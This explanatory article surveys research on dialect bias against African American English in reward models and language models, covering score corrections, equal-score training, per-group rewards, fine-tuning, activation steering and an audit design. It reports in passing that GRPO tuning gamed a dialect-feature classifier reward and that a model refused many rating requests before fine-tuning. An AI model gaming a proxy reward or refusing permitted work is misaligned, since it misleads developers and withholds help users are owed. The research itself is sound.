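Without such votes, a developer could measure the average score gap on paired texts and add it to the score of every AAE answer. The system would then have to recognise AAE, which existing software does unreliably. A fixed correction also would not fix the drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found when both answers were in AAE.

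The right correction may also depend on the subject. Averaged over the ten reward models that Yang tested, answers to programming questions scored 0.43 points higher when the question was in SAE than when it was in AAE, but answers to planning questions scored 0.14 points lower. The average difference across all four subjects is about 0.06 points. Subtracting that average in every subject would leave most of the gap in programming and widen the one in planning.

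Other methods edit the reward model itself. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five strong reward models and found persistent biases towards longer, flattering and overconfident answers. A simple edit reduced some biases without making the scores less accurate overall, but it didn't work on others. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a method that finds the superficial features a reward model is sensitive to and adjusts how much each one counts. It raised scores on three tests of robustness by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on average. A dialect penalty may be harder to edit out than a preference for length if the reward model treats each feature of AAE as a separate mistake.

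### Training on pairs that should score equally

A developer can also add training pairs with the same answer in SAE and in AAE, and record the vote on each pair as evenly split. The loss for such a pair is lowest when the two scores are equal.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a bonus of 1.5 for SAE.

| Answer | Score with the bonus | Score after equal scoring |
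|---|---|---|
| Correct, in SAE | 2.5 | 1 |
| Correct, in AAE | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, in SAE | 1.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, in AAE | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus, the wrong SAE answer beats the correct AAE one. Equal scoring fixes this, and the correct answer wins in either dialect.

But equal scoring can also remove a preference that speakers hold. Suppose AAE speakers want help finishing a message to a cousin and choose the AAE ending 80 per cent of the time. That preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points. Equal scoring sets the gap to zero, so a model that wrote SAE endings 90 per cent of the time before tuning will still do so afterwards. If the reward model had kept the gap, the tuned model would write AAE endings almost every time with *k* at 0.1. Equal scoring would also erase the preference for SAE answers that most AAE speakers showed in Basoah and colleagues' experiment.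 A developer could avoid both losses by requiring equal scores only for accuracy and letting speakers' votes set the scores for wording.

The nearest published test concerns features of style other than dialect. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answers in existing comparisons to add a feature such as jargon or vagueness, then trained reward models further on the results. The models disagreed with most human raters on 39.4 per cent of test pairs before this training and 32.5 per cent after it. Their scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

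Disagreement between the reward models and people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery. It probably rose because the added feature always appeared in the losing answer, which trained the reward models to score it lower. They had already chosen lists about as often as people did, and flattering answers less often. The smaller changes are uncertain because people judged only 100 pairs per feature. But the results suggest that a developer who made SAE answers lose every time would replace a bias towards SAE with a bias against it.

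### Separate rewards for different groups

MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) sorts raters into groups with similar preferences and learns a reward model for each group. It then tunes the language model to raise the average reward of whichever group is worst off. The method infers the groups from votes, so raters don't have to state their dialect.

In the earlier example, 80 per cent of raters choose the standard wording 60 per cent of the time, and the rest choose it 30 per cent of the time. A single reward model turned an even split into 83 to 17 in favour of the standard. With separate rewards for each group, the standard wording scores 0.41 higher for the majority, and the non-standard wording scores 0.85 higher for the minority. If each group gets 0 for the wording it likes less, and we ignore the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the worse-off group's average reward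 is highest when the model uses the standard wording 68 per cent of the time.

Reward scores have no natural zero, however, so the developer has to choose how to compare the groups' scores, and the choice changes the result. If we instead set each group's average for the two wordings to 0, the best figure is 50 per cent. Either way, a model that picks a dialect at random will often give people the one they like less. The method also needs votes on AAE answers, because otherwise it may sort raters by their taste for short or cheerful answers.

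### Fine-tuning a model to judge both dialects alike

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B rate the writing in AAE and SAE tweets equally. They first had it rate each SAE tweet by itself on the 12 traits from their main experiment. They then fine-tuned it on about 1,400 pairs to give the AAE version the same ratings.

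When the model rated tweets separately, fine-tuning reduced the gap between dialects for about half of the traits. When it rated them side by side, fine-tuning reduced the gap for four traits and increased it for eight. The target ratings came from single tweets, which may be why the improvement did not carry over to comparisons. Instructing the model not to let dialect influence its ratings also had mixed effects, and the researchers considered this less reliable than fine-tuning.

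It is hard to tell which traits improved, because the paper's introduction lists intelligence among them while its results section lists it among those that got worse. The averages before and after fine-tuning may also cover different tweets, because the researchers left refusals out of the analysis and the model refused much less often after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it refused to rate 42 per cent of AAE tweets and 39 per cent of SAE tweets when given them separately. Afterwards, it refused about 5 and 3 per cent.

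Kondapally and colleagues chose the SAE ratings as the target because those ratings were less negative, and say they do not mean to treat SAE as the norm. They also warn that equal ratings may be superficial. A model could learn to give tweets matching ratings and still recommend an AAE speaker for a worse job.

### How six models continue AAE

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open models, from the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 and Phi-4 to Llama 3.1 70B. Its researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash translate 17,479 AAE tweets into SAE and back into AAE. Three AAE speakers checked 2,000 of the results.

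In the first test, the models labelled each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. When a model gave the original AAE tweet and its back-translation the same label, it still gave the SAE version a different one in 13 to 48 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The two least consistent models, Llama and DeepSeek-R1, also often changed their label between the two AAE versions, so some of their inconsistency is probably a general sensitivity to wording.

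For the second test, the researchers split each tweet in two and measured the probability each model assigned to an AAE ending and an SAE ending. All six models assigned the SAE ending a higher probability, even after an AAE opening. But Gemini had written the SAE endings and people had written the AAE ones, and machine-written text may be easier for models to predict. Comparing the SAE endings with the back-translated AAE ones, which Gemini also wrote, would have separated the effect of dialect from the effect of authorship.

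The models also had to choose between the two endings. After an AAE opening, four chose the SAE ending more often, DeepSeek-R1 was evenly split and Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63 per cent of the time. But when the researchers cut the tweets in a different place, all six chose the AAE ending more than half the time. They attribute the difference to endings that repeated or omitted a word at the join, which models avoid for reasons unrelated to dialect.

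In every model, the preference for SAE was strongest for tweets with features such as negative concord, as in *ain't nobody*, and weaker for tweets with markers such as habitual *be*. These were different tweets, so their subject or tone may have contributed to the difference. A better test of negative concord would change only that feature in each tweet.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

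To steer a model, the researchers recorded its internal activations for 7,000 openings in AAE and the same openings in SAE. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction from SAE towards AAE. They then added a multiple of this direction at four of the model's layers while it ran, without changing its parameters. They chose the layers by testing where the addition most affected the preference for AAE endings.

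They compared this with giving the model four worked examples and with fine-tuning a small set of added parameters on endings that matched the opening. The table shows the percentage of 2,000 pairs in which each model chose the AAE ending after an AAE opening.

| Model | Unchanged | Four examples | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3 | 32.6 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 56.9 |
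| Mistral Small | 29.5 | 36.3 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8 | 51.6 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9 | 48.4 | 51.8 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3 | 48.1 | 53.7 | 65.4 |

Steering worked best on every model, though the best steered model still chose the SAE ending a third of the time. The side effects were mostly small. After SAE openings, the models chose SAE endings almost as often as before, and their general knowledge and mathematics scores changed by at most 2.5 points. However, too much steering does harm. At the highest strength, Phi-4 chose the SAE ending after an SAE opening only 68 per cent of the time, down from 89 per cent.

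The starting figures are hard to reconcile with the audit. Gemma 3's starting figure for choosing AAE was 43 per cent, but in the audit it was 63 per cent. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* explains that the two parts used different sets of tweets, but with 2,000 pairs, chance alone is unlikely to produce such a large gap.

Three AAE speakers on the research team also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 openings, without knowing which was which. In 73.0 per cent of their judgments the steered text matched the dialect better, and in 9.8 per cent the unsteered text did. They found the AAE exaggerated in 35.2 per cent of the unsteered texts but only 5.1 per cent of the steered ones. So steering added dialect features and also reduced the models' misuse of them.

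Steering could suit tools that help people finish their own messages, but it is less suitable for an assistant's explanations because many AAE speakers prefer those in SAE. The experiments covered only sentiment labels and continuations, so they don't show whether a steered model would rate AAE speakers more fairly as job applicants.

### A reward for dialect features

Preference tuning could also teach a model to write in a dialect if the reward measures the right thing. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) start from the view that models increasingly understand non-standard English but reply only in standard English. They gave three small open models extra pretraining on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English. They then fine-tuned some versions on ordinary answers and others on answers converted by rules into Australian, Indian or Northern British English.

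The extra training did not reliably improve understanding. On a test in rule-generated AAE, Qwen's score rose from 56 to 66 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, while Llama's barely changed and Gemma's fell from 53 to 44 per cent.

Raters familiar with each variety compared the answers of a Llama model fine-tuned on the converted answers with those of an ordinary chat version. Excluding ties, they judged the fine-tuned model's answers more dialectal 84 per cent of the time for Indian English and 87 per cent for Northern British English, but only 48 per cent for Australian English.

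The researchers next tried to strengthen the dialect with a reward based mainly on how many dialect features a classifier detected. The classifier detected the most features in answers from one tuning method, GRPO, but human raters did not consistently find those answers more dialectal than answers from fine-tuning alone. When the raters compared three tuning methods, they did not rank GRPO first for any of the three varieties, and an AI judge ranked it last for all of them.

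The classifier rewarded dialect features regardless of context. One answer tuned for Northern British English refers to decisions that "align with me core values". Using *me* for "my" is a real feature of the dialect, but few speakers would combine it with such corporate language. Only two raters judged each variety, and they assessed how dialectal the answers were, not whether they were better. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about rewarding a model for the number of dialect features it uses.

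### A minimal audit of a reward model

A developer can test a reward model before and after any of these changes. Mire and colleagues provide a template, but people should write the texts. The developer needs a correct and a wrong answer to each question, and speakers of each variety then write their own version of the question and both answers. The table lists the main comparisons for AAE.

| Comparison | What it measures |
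|---|---|
| Correct against wrong answer, first with everything in SAE and then in AAE | How much accuracy the reward model loses in AAE |
| The same correct answer in SAE and AAE | The bonus for SAE |
| The same pair after an SAE question and after an AAE one | Whether the bonus depends on the user's dialect |
| A correct answer in one dialect against a wrong one in the other | How often dialect outweighs content |
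| An SAE answer against a paraphrase and a misspelled copy | How much any change of wording affects the score |

For users, the most important test compares correct and wrong answers across dialects. If a correct AAE answer loses to a wrong SAE one 18 per cent of the time, and a correct SAE answer loses to a wrong AAE one 9 per cent of the time, the bonus for SAE is changing which information the reward model favours.

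Different speakers should check that each pair means the same thing and sounds natural. Two checkers may not be enough, since Painter and colleagues' raters for Australian English agreed little more than chance would predict. Software is a poor substitute for human checkers. Yang used a model to score how similar two texts are in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Sentences converted by rule scored above 0.98 against their SAE originals, but AAE tweets scored only 0.92 against human translations. A developer who relied on such scores could prefer text made by rules, even though the rules sometimes change the meaning.

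The audit should cover several varieties, such as AAE, Indian English and Nigerian English, and report each one separately. It should also break results down by subject, because opposite gaps can cancel out when subjects are combined. Each effect size needs a margin of error. With 200 pairs, a measured effect of 0.2 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.34. With 600 pairs, the interval would narrow to between 0.12 and 0.28.

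Losses of accuracy take more questions to detect. Suppose accuracy is 4 points lower in AAE, the average drop for the reward models Mire and colleagues tested, and that the model is right in only one of the two dialects on 12 per cent of questions. The developer would then need about 600 questions, or 1,800 texts per variety including both answers to each question, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. A smaller audit can still find a large bonus for SAE, but it cannot rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

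The developer must also keep the audit texts out of the training data. A reward model trained on them could score them equally and still give lower scores to AAE that wasn't in its training data.
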